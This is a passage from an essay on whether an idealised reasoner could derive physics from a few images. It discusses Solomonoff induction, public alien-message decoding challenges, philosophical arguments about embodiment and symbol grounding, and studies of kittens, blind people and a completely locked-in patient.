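The left side of Einstein's equation describes the curvature of space and time, together with a constant, and the right side describes the matter and energy there. titotal replies that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols and that Einstein's equation "gets ugly fast" when someone writes out all its terms. The commenter answers that Newton's law looks short partly because people take flat space for granted, which a mind that had spent many lifetimes studying the geometry of curved spaces might not do.

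titotal also says that a programmer who wanted to simulate a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant downward force. The commenter objects that this confuses the length of a theory's statement with the work of calculating its predictions, and Solomonoff induction penalises only length. That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't rescue the apple claim, because "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate" is also a much shorter statement than Einstein's equation. The longer theory could overtake it only by explaining something else in the picture.

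Some commenters think a perfect reasoner could work out physics from a few images. They argue that apples and grass depend on chemistry, which a purely Newtonian world might not support, so a reasoner that worked out which simple laws can produce living things might arrive at modern physics. titotal replies that both pictures in the post, which show the apple and the grass, are computer graphics made by programs that contain no theory of gravity, whether Newton's or Einstein's.

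The two sides end up closer than they began. titotal accepts that general relativity might count as the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the equations of electromagnetism and the evidence that light always travels at the same speed. The commenter agrees that this knowledge makes the theory more natural and says they are not defending the claim about three frames.

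Another exchange concerns how much a program must contain besides the laws. To print the pixels of the film, it must also describe a camera, an apple, a planet and where they all are. One commenter expects, without having calculated it, that these descriptions would be much longer than the laws, and suspects that the reasoner would accept more complicated laws if they made the descriptions shorter. Another, also without a calculation, guesses that the laws need less than a kilobyte and the descriptions perhaps a megabyte, which a few images could plausibly determine.

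According to the same comments, Yudkowsky estimated that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down. If so, the laws are very simple but not necessarily easy to find, because there are about 3 × 10^150 strings of 500 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real superintelligence would need shortcuts to find the right string, and Solomonoff induction doesn't provide any.

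### Having a theory and having reason to believe it

titotal argues against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. On titotal's reading, the superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and would find Einstein's fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. The post admits that Yudkowsky might only mean that the superintelligence would invent the equations, but says that a monkey at a typewriter could also write them down. What matters to titotal is whether the frames give it knowledge that it could use.

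A Solomonoff reasoner has Einstein's theory on its list before the first frame arrives, because the list contains every computable theory. But titotal is right that three frames of an apple give no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, or Newton's to a constant downward force. "Under direct consideration" seems to mean something between being listed and being believed, namely that the theory ranks high enough to be worth testing. Whether Einstein's theory would rank that high depends on program lengths that nobody has worked out.

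Yudkowsky is still right about the more general point that people have not come near the limit of what they could learn from their observations. Mathematicians can also develop ideas before anyone has a physical use for them, as Bernhard Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later needed. This supports step 4 of the argument when it comes to thinking of theories, but much less when it comes to working out which theory is true. titotal expects that an AI with the same information would deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did, but not without the experiments.

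### Could anyone read the images at all?

titotal assumes that the AI can already see the pictures, and warns that this is "by no means guaranteed". An image file is a string of bits, and a reader who knows nothing about it has to work out where one pixel ends and the next begins.

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a reader can find the row length by trying different ones and keeping the one that makes each pixel most like the one below it. The length of a message can also be a clue. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope sent a drawing of 1,679 bits into space. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, the only rectangle the bits can fill, other than a single line, is 23 by 73. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a newer method that looks for order in a string of bits and could reveal the number and size of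 the message's dimensions.

The many possible formats make this difficult. A pixel might have one value or four, and each value might take 8 bits or 24. Most image files are also compressed, which removes much of the repetition that a reader would look for, and good encryption leaves none that anyone could detect without the key.

*Contest: An Alien Message*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2022, tested some of this. It gave readers a file with no description of its contents and two weeks to find a short program that would generate it. They could work together. The file held 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, or 134,080 bits in all.

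They solved it in two days. Every eighth byte took one of only four values, which fits a standard format computers use for fractional numbers. A reader called gjm identified the format. Read that way, the file began 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05. Another reader, harfe, noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one (0.65 is half of 1.3) and found the rest of the rule by trying combinations.

The program looks at the next two unused numbers in the list, *a* and *b*. If either has an absolute value greater than 2, it adds *a*/2 to the end of the list and moves on by one number. Otherwise it adds *ab* + 1, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, and moves on by two. harfe's version was about twenty lines long and reproduced the file exactly.

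This is good evidence that people can find a simple rule in unexplained data, but weak evidence about whether they could decode an alien format, because the numbers were in a human format that several participants already knew. One participant, who had argued that people can't decode arbitrary files, was disappointed that the encoding was so trivial, and the organiser later agreed that the contest had been too easy. The file also contained every number the process had produced, whereas a physicist usually gets a few measurements of a much larger system.

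A follow-up, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, used a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. Its creator would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it, and partly wanted to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs. Checking a million candidate programs at ten minutes each would take 19 years.

*Eavesdropping on Aliens* came closer to the question about images. Its creator hid a picture in an invented radio format, which stored each pixel as four groups of six bits and added an extra bit after each group for detecting errors. A reader called Mateon1 displayed the file as a raw image, tried different widths, and recognised a crystal of the metal bismuth within an hour and a half. Mateon1 was still grouping the bits wrongly, and the creator had not expected the picture to be visible that way. By the next morning, Mateon1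 had worked out most of the format.

The challenge also tested a prediction by a reader, faul_sname, that the best way to compress such a file would be to model the scene it showed and then correct the errors. The prediction did not hold. Mateon1's best method for this file produced 712,439 bytes, excluding headers, against 713,248 for a general-purpose program working on the rearranged data, and neither contained a model of the crystal. About 465,000 of those bytes were needed to store random noise that the creator had added, so most of the information left in the file was not about the crystal. faul_sname withdrew an earlier claim to be able to beat the best general-purpose programs.

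Mateon1 could find the picture from regularities in the data, but had to know what bismuth looks like to recognise it. A larger public experiment, A Sign in Space, separated these two tasks more clearly. The artist Daniela DePaulis and her collaborators designed a simulated alien message, which a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent to three observatories on Earth. DePaulis reports in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that a father and daughter decoded it on 7 June 2024, more than a year after the project began. They found a simple image of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. According to Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded ‘Alien’ Signal From Mars*, people were still debating what the message meant.

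## Does thinking about the world require a body?

Mateon1 could recognise the crystal in an unexplained file because they already knew what bismuth looks like. An agent that had only ever received symbols would lack that advantage. Some philosophers and AI researchers believe it could not think about bismuth, or anything else in the world, at all. If they are right, step 4 of the argument fails for that agent, because no amount of intelligence would turn its symbols into knowledge.

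The embodiment objection has two versions. If having a body is part of thinking, as having legs is part of walking, then nothing without a body can think. If having a body is only how creatures usually learn to think, a mind might keep thinking after losing its body, or learn to think without one. Every intelligent creature that we know of has a body, but this fits both versions equally well.

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

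Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where looking up a word only leads to more Chinese words. He thinks someone who already speaks another language might manage this with difficulty, much as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts by relying on their own language and experience of the world. He thinks it is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, whose position is closer to that of a computer that manipulates symbols only by their shapes.

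The computer lacks *grounding*, a connection between its symbols and the things outside them that gives the symbols meaning. Harnad says that expecting to fix this by attaching a camera badly underestimates how hard it is to pick out the things that the symbols refer to. He proposes that a learner first forms "iconic representations", copies of the shapes that objects cast on its senses, which let it judge how alike two horses look. It then learns which features reliably distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. After that it can learn new words by description. Someone who can already pick out horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by reading that it is a horse with stripes.

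On this account, only the elementary symbols need a direct connection to the world, and the rest can arrive as text. The elementary symbols require a sense, but it may be a narrow one, since blind people have learned to recognise faces from a grid of pins pressing on their backs. Harnad's scheme doesn't obviously need hands either, although he lists manipulating objects among the abilities a theory of the mind has to explain. If he is right, an agent needs at least one sense to mean anything by its symbols, and even a poor one is enough, though the agent may take a long time to learn them.

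### Skills, robots and living things

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people understand their surroundings against a background of practical know-how, such as how to move through a crowded room. He doubted that anyone could write this background down as facts and rules, because each rule would need another rule to specify when it applies, and so on without end. In his view, people escape this regress because their bodies, skills and needs make some things stand out as important.

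This is a strong argument against a system that contains only explicit rules. It is less clear what it shows about one that acquires skills through training, as artificial neural networks do. Nobody gives such a network a rule for recognising a horse. Dreyfus's argument would still apply if the network needed a body to acquire the relevant skills, but the regress alone doesn't establish that.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar position through engineering. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he names embodiment and "situatedness" as the two cornerstones of his approach to AI. Situatedness means dealing directly with one's surroundings instead of with an abstract description of them. A companion paper, *Intelligence without representation*, describes robots with several layers of control. One layer keeps the robot from hitting things, another makes it wander and a third makes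 it explore. The layers connect sensors to motors fairly directly, and none needs a complete model of the room because the robot can always look again.

A robot that looks again instead of remembering constantly depends on its interface, so a slow channel would severely hamper it. That gives an agent with a narrow interface a reason to keep a good model, which physicists have to do anyway because they can't look at a proton. Brooks showed that a machine can get about with surprisingly little internal modelling, but this doesn't show that it could do physics the same way, or that it needs a body to do physics.

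*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposes operating systems and databases as alternative environments, partly because experiments with software are cheaper. These environments are real rather than simulated, since a file that a program deletes is actually gone. A program working in them would be situated but have no body, so it would have one of Brooks's two cornerstones without the other.

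In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch made the more radical claim that a thinking creature "enacts" its world through its history of sensing and acting, rather than forming pictures of a world that is already there. Colour is one of their main examples. Pigeons have different colour vision from ours, and on the enactive view neither species sees the one true set of colours, because colours depend partly on the animal.

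On this view, the body, or at least its activity, is part of thinking and not merely a cause of it. The implications for an agent with a narrow interface depend on how much activity the view requires. A program that types commands and reads the results also has a history of sensing and acting, so perhaps it enacts a rather thin world, but if only living bodies count, it has no world at all. The colour example does not decide between these readings. It is also hard to see how the example could extend to the number two, since pigeons and people presumably don't each have their own version of it.

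### The pure thinker

The fullest case on the other side is the philosopher David Chalmers's lecture *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). It argues against what he calls the "sense-thought thesis", that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. Chalmers defines sensing broadly so that the thesis isn't too easy to refute. Input from outside, sensory experience and image-like representation each count as sensing, and so does feeling one's own body. A *pure thinker* is a being that can think but has never had any of these.

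Aristotle and Aquinas both accepted the sense-thought thesis for human beings, but allowed that angels and God could think without senses. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in empty space, with his eyes covered, no air moving against him, and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna had no doubt that this man would affirm his own existence, though he would not affirm that he had limbs. Chalmers points out that the floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has eyes, even if he can't use them, and he might feel his body from the inside. The example suggests that someone can think without using their senses, but Chalmers wants to show that a thinker could have no senses at all.

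Chalmers's own argument begins with a computer that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. We seem able to conceive of such a machine without senses. Chalmers relies on the principle that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible unless something defeats the inference, so he looks for anything that would defeat it here.

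The most important objection is that thinking might have a hidden essence. Scientists discovered that water is H2O, and they might similarly discover that all human thinking consists of some underlying state that requires senses. The arithmetic machine would then only be doing something superficially similar to thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that concepts like thinking aren't so closely tied to human beings, and that even if they were, a machine that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks.

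The other candidates each have a weak form, which he mostly accepts, and a strong form, which he rejects:

- Sensory experience is part of some concepts, such as red. The strong form says that it is part of every concept, including two.
- Some thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings. Having the concept of water plausibly requires some connection with water, but it is hard to say what connection "plus" would require.
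- Some thinking extends into tools such as notebooks. Chalmers and Andy Clark argued for this themselves, by comparing such cases with thinking that goes on entirely in the head, so their argument assumes that some thinking does.
- Some thinking involves the body or its movements. Chalmers cites recent reviews which find this much more plausible than the claim that all thinking does.

Only the strong forms would rule out a pure thinker. This seems to me the most useful part of the lecture, because it applies whether or not one accepts the conceivability argument.

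 Much of the evidence for embodied thinking supports the weak forms, and people then use it to defend the strong ones.

The conceivability argument is less secure. Someone who agrees with Harnad will say that the imagined machine only shuffles symbols, and that calling this "judging" assumes what the argument is meant to show. Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive. He also thinks that a human being with no working senses from birth would very probably never learn to think. So he denies that senses are part of all thinking, but leaves open that people need them to develop thought.

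### What a pure thinker could and could not know

According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, itself, causes, laws, chance and truth. It could also entertain scientific hypotheses, such as that three quantities are related by a certain law. But it could not fully grasp red, painful or loud, or what it is to walk or dance. It could understand space as a mathematical structure, but would probably miss something we get from perceiving it. It could not think of Barack Obama by name, only as whoever fits some description.

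Chalmers says he is discussing what a pure thinker could think, not what it would have reason to believe. A pure thinker might formulate Einstein's field equation, but like the Solomonoff reasoner before the first frame of film, it would have no evidence that anything obeys the equation. Chalmers suggests one exception, that a pure thinker able to observe its own thoughts might develop a small science of what causes them.

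Chalmers then gives the pure thinker a text channel and calls the result a "pure thinker/talker". It can now learn far more, because people can tell it mathematical results, scientific laws and history. It can also acquire concepts that it couldn't have formed alone. For example, the name "Obama" reaches it through a chain of speakers that leads back to Obama, and Chalmers thinks such a chain is enough for it to think about Obama.

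Harnad's dictionary example suggests an objection. An agent that has read about water still can't pick out water, and on his account that ability grounds the word. Chalmers and Harnad are asking for different things. To learn physics from a book, an agent may only need its words to refer to the right things, but running an experiment requires someone to recognise that the liquid on the floor is water and that it is coming from the cooling system.

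The missing sensory concepts probably matter less to physics than one might expect. Chalmers uses a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she leaves, she learns what red looks like. He doubts that an ideal reasoner in her position could then answer any question that she couldn't answer before. Every physicist is in something like Mary's position with respect to protons, which have no look or feel.

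Language models, which learn by predicting text, also provide some evidence. In March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Chalmers took opposite sides in a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness on whether these models need sensory grounding to understand language. Chalmers reported in his lecture that text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4, a model from that year, did about equally well on standardised tests. He also cited studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, in which models trained on text arranged colours and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern as models also trained on images.

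Similarly, a little further training can adapt a text model to control a body, which leads Chalmers to suggest that reading gives a model much of the background that Dreyfus thought it would lack. This is reasonable evidence against a sharp divide between knowing facts and knowing how to act. However, people with eyes and hands wrote the text. The results show that a model can recover much of what these people put into words, but not whether it could have discovered any of it without them.

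### Grounding without a body

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) takes a position between Harnad's and Chalmers's. Ma and Narayanan look at five published definitions of intelligence and conclude that an agent would satisfy all of them if it had four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causality, and the ability to learn from experience. They then ask what each property requires.

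Three of the four properties need grounding, they say, and none needs a body, by which they mean a spatial presence in the physical world. Prediction doesn't need grounding, because language models predict text very well from its statistics alone. Motivation requires an agent to rank some states above others, and only something outside the symbols can make one state better than another. To understand causes, the agent has to act and see what happens, in surroundings that follow consistent rules. Learning from experience requires a way to score results and a method for improving them, and programs have become better than any human at chess and Go this way.

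The argument is persuasive about intelligence in general, but knowledge of physics is a harder case. An agent that learns by acting in a consistent environment learns the rules of that environment. An agent that plays Go learns about Go, and one that acts on the internet learns how websites respond and what people have written. It can test a claim about metals only if a person or machine it can reach online handles metal.

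Ma and Narayanan come close to saying this themselves. They consider the objection that only a body can provide physical intuition, a feel for how objects behave. They answer that an agent can be intelligent without it, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, which might be digital. They add that programs have learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual data alone. But they concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient compared with having a body, and that bodily experience may be the only tractable way to acquire physical intuition.

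### Is low bandwidth only a practical problem?

They also consider the objection that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for reality. They call this "a practical constraint, not a theoretical one" and give three reasons.

The first argument is the sampling theorem, which says that a continuous signal can be reconstructed perfectly from separate samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency. This shows that there is nothing wrong with digital signals as such, but the theorem also sets a minimum sampling rate, so it can hardly show that the rate doesn't matter. The next argument is that human senses have limited resolution. The evidence cited is a study in which listeners could not tell when high-resolution recordings had passed through a CD-quality stage. CD-quality stereo has two channels, each with 44,100 samples per second at 16 bits per sample, for a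 total of about 1.4 million bits per second. An agent receiving one bit per second would need about 16 days to take in one second of this audio.

Their remaining reason is that an agent can combine text with images, sound and other kinds of data. That would certainly help, but it would do so by widening the agent's interface.

It is fair to call this limit practical if that means it is a limit on rate. But the data-rate theorem also sets a minimum channel capacity for controlling a system that keeps changing, and that constraint is theoretical.

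### The cooperative human

To show what intelligence without a body might look like, Ma and Narayanan describe a language model that works on the internet, stores its memories in files, and writes its own tools. Its task is to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or data processing, compare what each earns, and do more of whatever pays best.

It also has a human assistant, who sets its goals, answers its questions and does what it asks. The assistant transfers money, completes identity checks and passes the tests websites use to keep programs out. Ma and Narayanan require that all the ideas come from the agent, so that the assistant adds no intelligence. They think an ideal version could, under this rule, complete tasks as complex as those the assistant can complete.

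But the agent has the use of a human body through its assistant, who has eyes, hands and a bank account. This matters little for selling software, where the assistant mostly deals with obstacles that people have put up to keep programs out. It would matter much more for building a cyclotron, because the assistant would do all the soldering and would also have to decide which of their observations were worth reporting.

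The example therefore shows that an agent may not need a body of its own, but not that it could produce physical knowledge without access to any body.

### What counts as a body?

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, argue that embodied agents are the necessary next step towards general AI. They mainly object that language models learn from fixed collections of data and don't "care" about the truth. An agent that had to keep itself going in a changing world would find out that false beliefs harm it. It would also gather its own data and learn which sights and sounds go together from their happening at the same time. They also cite an experiment on kittens in which moving around mattered as well as seeing.

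This is a good case for learning by acting. Whether it is also a case for bodies depends on the definition. Theirs is very broad and covers anything that can perceive, interact with, learn from, adapt to and influence its environment, such as an intelligent router that learns to manage traffic on a telecommunications network. Ma and Narayanan present their internet agent as having no body, but it would seem to qualify too, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

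Paolo and colleagues also expect much of the training to take place in simulators. This may be a sensible way to teach a robot to walk, but it is limited as a way to discover how the world works, because a simulator contains only the physics that its programmers put in.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) uses a much stricter definition and argues from biology that no algorithm can have embodied agency, even inside a robot. Living things make themselves. A cell's genes carry the code for its enzymes, and the enzymes copy and read the genes, so its "hardware" and "software" continually produce each other. Engineers design computers to keep the two separate. A cell also grows its own means of sensing and acting, whereas people must give a program sensors, motors and rules for using them.

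Jaeger draws two consequences from this. First, an organism has a goal of its own, to stay alive, while a program's goals always come from somebody else. Second, an organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and most problems are poorly defined, so it has to work out what is relevant before it can solve anything. An algorithm operates in a "small world" of formatted data, where every problem is already well defined. Computing what is relevant leads to a regress like Dreyfus's, because the computation would need a well-defined set of options to search, and choosing those options already requires knowing what is relevant.

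Jaeger's argument does not depend on bandwidth. A bacterium that can tell food from poison and swim towards the food is an agent in his sense, despite its narrow interface, while a robot with a hundred cameras is not. If he is right, widening a program's interface would not help it become an agent.

The claim about small worlds seems to confuse the format of data with what the data are about. The numbers from ATLAS are well formatted, but physicists still had to work hard to find out what produced them. A program that receives the same numbers doesn't automatically have access to everything that matters about them. The point about goals is stronger, but it is not clear that a borrowed goal prevents an agent from finding things out. Jaeger accepts that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks, including long mathematical proofs. If his argument is sound, people always have to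 frame the problem, which would seriously limit an agent working alone but would limit an agent working with people less.

### A narrow link inside the agent

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) is about the design of current AI agents and makes no claim about what minds are. In such an agent, a language model writes text, and ordinary software around it, called the runtime, turns that text into action. The runtime gives the model a list of its tools, carries out its requests, returns the results as text, stores its memories and controls when the agent stops. The "cut" is the boundary between the model and the runtime, and everything that crosses it must be text or some similar code.

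According to the paper, this arrangement has advantages. People wrote the model's training text after much trial and error, so the model starts with solutions that would take a lot of work to rediscover. The model can pass calculations to reliable programs. People can also record and restrict what passes through the interface.

The same boundary makes agents brittle. Small changes to the wording of a prompt or the format of a tool request can change what an agent does, even when the task stays the same. A badly designed runtime can make a model look less capable than it is until a minor repair fixes the problem. A model that has learned mainly from records of other people's actions may also misjudge whether its own actions will work. The paper contrasts this with the brain, where signals about bodily state, errors and arousal are continuously available without first being translated into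 words.

That contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Zheng and Meister's estimate implies that deliberate human decisions also carry information at a low rate, and that faster systems in the brain and spinal cord turn them into movement. The brain also seems to have had long practice, during which the fast and slow parts adapted to each other. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes something comparable in AI. When developers train models on the results of using tools, the models learn for themselves when to stop and how to recover from mistakes, and become less sensitive to the details of the runtime. This can happen without widening the link, which suggests that much of the brittleness comes from a poor fit between the two sides, not from low bandwidth alone. The paper lists whether the cut limits what agents can do as an open question.

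### Bars and costs

The strict enactive view and, with some qualifications, Jaeger's are the arguments that imply a bodiless agent could know nothing at all. They are also the ones for which bandwidth is irrelevant, because they require a living body and no channel could replace one. Both depend on *all* thinking being bodily, and Chalmers seems right that the evidence so far supports this only for some thinking. Arithmetic remains the hardest example for them to account for.

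Harnad's argument, by contrast, applies to an agent that has no connection with the world, and a fairly narrow sensory channel would be enough to escape it. If Chalmers is right about names, text would be enough for many purposes. The agent would still not know how red looks or how walking feels, and it would lack some of our grasp of space. These are real gaps, but an agent with them could still understand an accelerator.

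Dreyfus's argument is harder to classify. If know-how could only come from having a body, an agent without one would be unable to do much experimental work, however much it had read. The results from language models make it less likely than it seemed in 1972 that know-how requires a body, at least for know-how that people have written about. To acquire other know-how, an agent without a body will probably need more data, more training or more help from people, as it will to develop physical intuition and to cope with brittle text interfaces. An agent that can get these will learn more slowly, and one that can't may never learn at all, even though no principle forbids it.

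## What do people and animals with restricted bodies come to know?

Some people and animals can sense or do much less than others of their kind. In a well-known experiment, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein restricted how kittens could move, to test whether a kitten has to move itself about to learn to use its eyes. They published the results in 1963 as *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*.

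The study used ten pairs of kittens. Eight of the pairs lived in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls, with the kittens at opposite ends of a bar that turned on a central post. One kitten wore a harness and walked. The other rode in a small gondola that a linkage moved whenever the first kitten moved, so both saw much the same stripes go by. They spent the rest of the day in the dark, where they could walk but not see.

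The walkers learned to use their eyes normally. The riders failed three tests:

- When someone lowers an ordinary kitten towards a table, it stretches out its paws before they touch. The riders did not.
- They did not blink when something came towards their faces.
- On a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other, they stepped down on the deep side about as often as the shallow one.

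After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the riders from the dark-reared pairs stretched out their paws normally and always chose the shallow side.

Both kittens in a pair received about the same amount of visual information. But only the walker's own steps changed what it saw, so only the walker could learn how the view changes with each step. More hours in the gondola would probably not have taught the rider this, so the gondola prevented this learning rather than slowing it. The limit was narrow, however. The riders failed only tests of movements that sight should guide, and they could still follow a moving object with their eyes. Held and Hein had no way to find out what else the riders had learned about the drum.

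### What people born blind know about appearance

John Locke supposed in the seventeenth century that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still think "yellow" meant a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people knew about common animals. The participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

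For each feature, the table shows how closely the two groups' piles matched (1 would be a perfect correlation) and how easy the feature is to describe. The measure of ease is the chance that two words picked at random from sighted people's descriptions of an animal's pile are the same.

| Feature | Match between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
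| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about the animals' colour, although colour is the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people mostly remembered what sighted people had told them, the two groups should have agreed most about it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. Colour is hard to infer this way, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

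The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted ones said skin. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich was the odd one out in shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot and 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was more accurate than sight for sharks. Most blind participants said correctly that sharks have scales, while most sighted ones said skin, and the scales are too fine to see easily.

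The difference over colour may have other causes. Blind people have felt shapes but never colours, so they may learn more from the word "round" than from "grey", as Locke thought. People may also seldom mention the colours of familiar animals. Touch does seem to matter. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people who had to express words by silent gesture gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that nobody handles, but about equally often for objects that people handle.

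*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared what blind and sighted people know about colour. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half of the 20 blind participants gave yellow as a common colour of bananas, compared with nearly all of the 19 sighted ones. But the groups agreed about how colour works. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgements about invented objects that nobody in either group could have seen, such as green gems that the people of an imaginary island used for power.

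People can even estimate how colourful a thing is without having seen it. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The blind participants' answers correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. One sighted participant explained that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention.

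These studies give step 4 some support, because reasoning replaced much of what the missing sense would have provided. They also show where reasoning stops helping. Nothing else that people know about bananas implies that they are yellow, so someone who can't see has to be told. One word is enough, but apparently blind people don't always hear it or remember it.

The participants also had ordinary hearing and hands. When they inferred a thing's appearance from its kind, they used kinds that other people had already sorted and named, mostly with the help of sight.

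### Seeing through the skin

A blind person can also get pictures through another sense. *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), by Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues, describes the first device that did this well, the ancestor of the head-mounted camera and grid of pins that Clark discusses. According to the passages from the paper in *A vision substitution system*, the user sat in a dental chair with 400 vibrating tips built into its back, in 20 rows of 20. A television camera stood on a tripod, and the tips reproduced its picture on the user's skin.

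If each tip is either on or off, one picture contains at most 400 bits, while the webcam frame in the falling-apple example contains more than seven million. Yet the six blind people who trained on the device learned to find and identify objects and people around the room. After enough practice, they felt the objects to be in front of the camera instead of on their backs. Bach-y-Rita adds in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness* that blind users could navigate rooms and halls.

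The users aimed the camera themselves, so like the kitten that walked, they controlled what they sensed. They could use their 400 bits on whatever part of the room they needed next, although examining it piece by piece must have taken longer than a glance. They also learned things about the room that were new to them, without anyone having to put those things into words first. In this respect, the device is better evidence about finding things out than the studies of animals and bananas. But it only let people find out things that a sighted person in the same room could see at once.

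### One character a minute

The slowest output anyone has used for real conversation may be that of a German man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Doctors diagnosed a form of it in 2015, when he was about 30, and by the end of that year he could no longer speak or walk. He communicated with his eyes, first through an eye tracker and later through relatives who watched for movements, until the movements became too faint to use in February 2019. He could still hear, but he was then *completely locked in*, meaning he had no reliable way to communicate by movement.

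*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man who had two arrays of 64 electrodes implanted in his brain in March 2019. For almost three months, the team asked him to try or imagine moving his eyes, hands, tongue or feet, but found no usable signal. They then played him a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the firing rate of a few of his neurons. He changed the pitch on his first attempt, and soon learned to hold it high for yes and low for no. He used these answers to accept or reject groups of letters, and then single letters, as a synthesised voice read them out.

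He took 89 hours to spell the messages that others could understand, which totaled 5,747 characters. An advanced typist would need less than ten minutes. Chaudhary and colleagues calculated his rate as 5.2 bits per minute, treating all 30 options on the speller as equally likely. Using Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, his rate was about one bit per minute.

He used these few bits well. On the second day of free spelling he thanked the team. He asked for his head to be higher when visitors came, for a beer through his feeding tube, and for an album by the band Tool, played loud. He asked his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. In several messages about the interface itself, he told the team to turn on word recognition, asked for a way to save and delete whole phrases, and asked why they couldn't leave the system on. The people around him already knew how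 to do nearly everything he asked for, so a short message could have a large effect. For example, one sentence telling everybody to put gel on his eyes more often could change his care for months.

The evidence comes from one patient, and the system was unreliable. He tried to spell on 107 days, and three of the paper's authors judged that he produced something intelligible on 44 of them. More sensitive tests might have found some muscle that he could still control. His speed is also not typical of brain implants. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man with ALS who could still try to speak. His implant eventually turned his attempts into text with 97.5% of the words correct. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the disease itself, or years without feedback from his muscles, may have made the locked-in man's neurons harder to control.

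Some researchers had proposed that people in his state stop forming intentions, because nothing they intend ever happens. His messages are good evidence that this isn't always true, and that thought can continue after voluntary movement is lost. We can't learn from them whether thought could have developed without movement, since he had moved and spoken normally for about 30 years.

### Helen Keller and Madeleine

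Helen Keller had only 19 months of ordinary sight and hearing. She was born in Alabama in 1880 and lost both senses to an illness before she had learned more than a few words. For the next five years she communicated by signs that she and her family made up. In March 1887 a teacher, Anne Sullivan, came to live with the family and began to spell words into Keller's hand. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller recalls standing at a pump while Sullivan held one of her hands under the water and spelled "water" into the other. She suddenly understood that the movements in her palm were the name of what she felt. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote about a dozen books.

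This is close to what Harnad's account of grounding would predict. Keller connected her first words to things through one sense, and could then learn most of the rest from other words. Her 19 months of sight and hearing may have helped, though it is hard to say how much. Touch also gave her more than words, since she could walk, swim and handle things and, like the users of the vibrating chair, choose what to explore.

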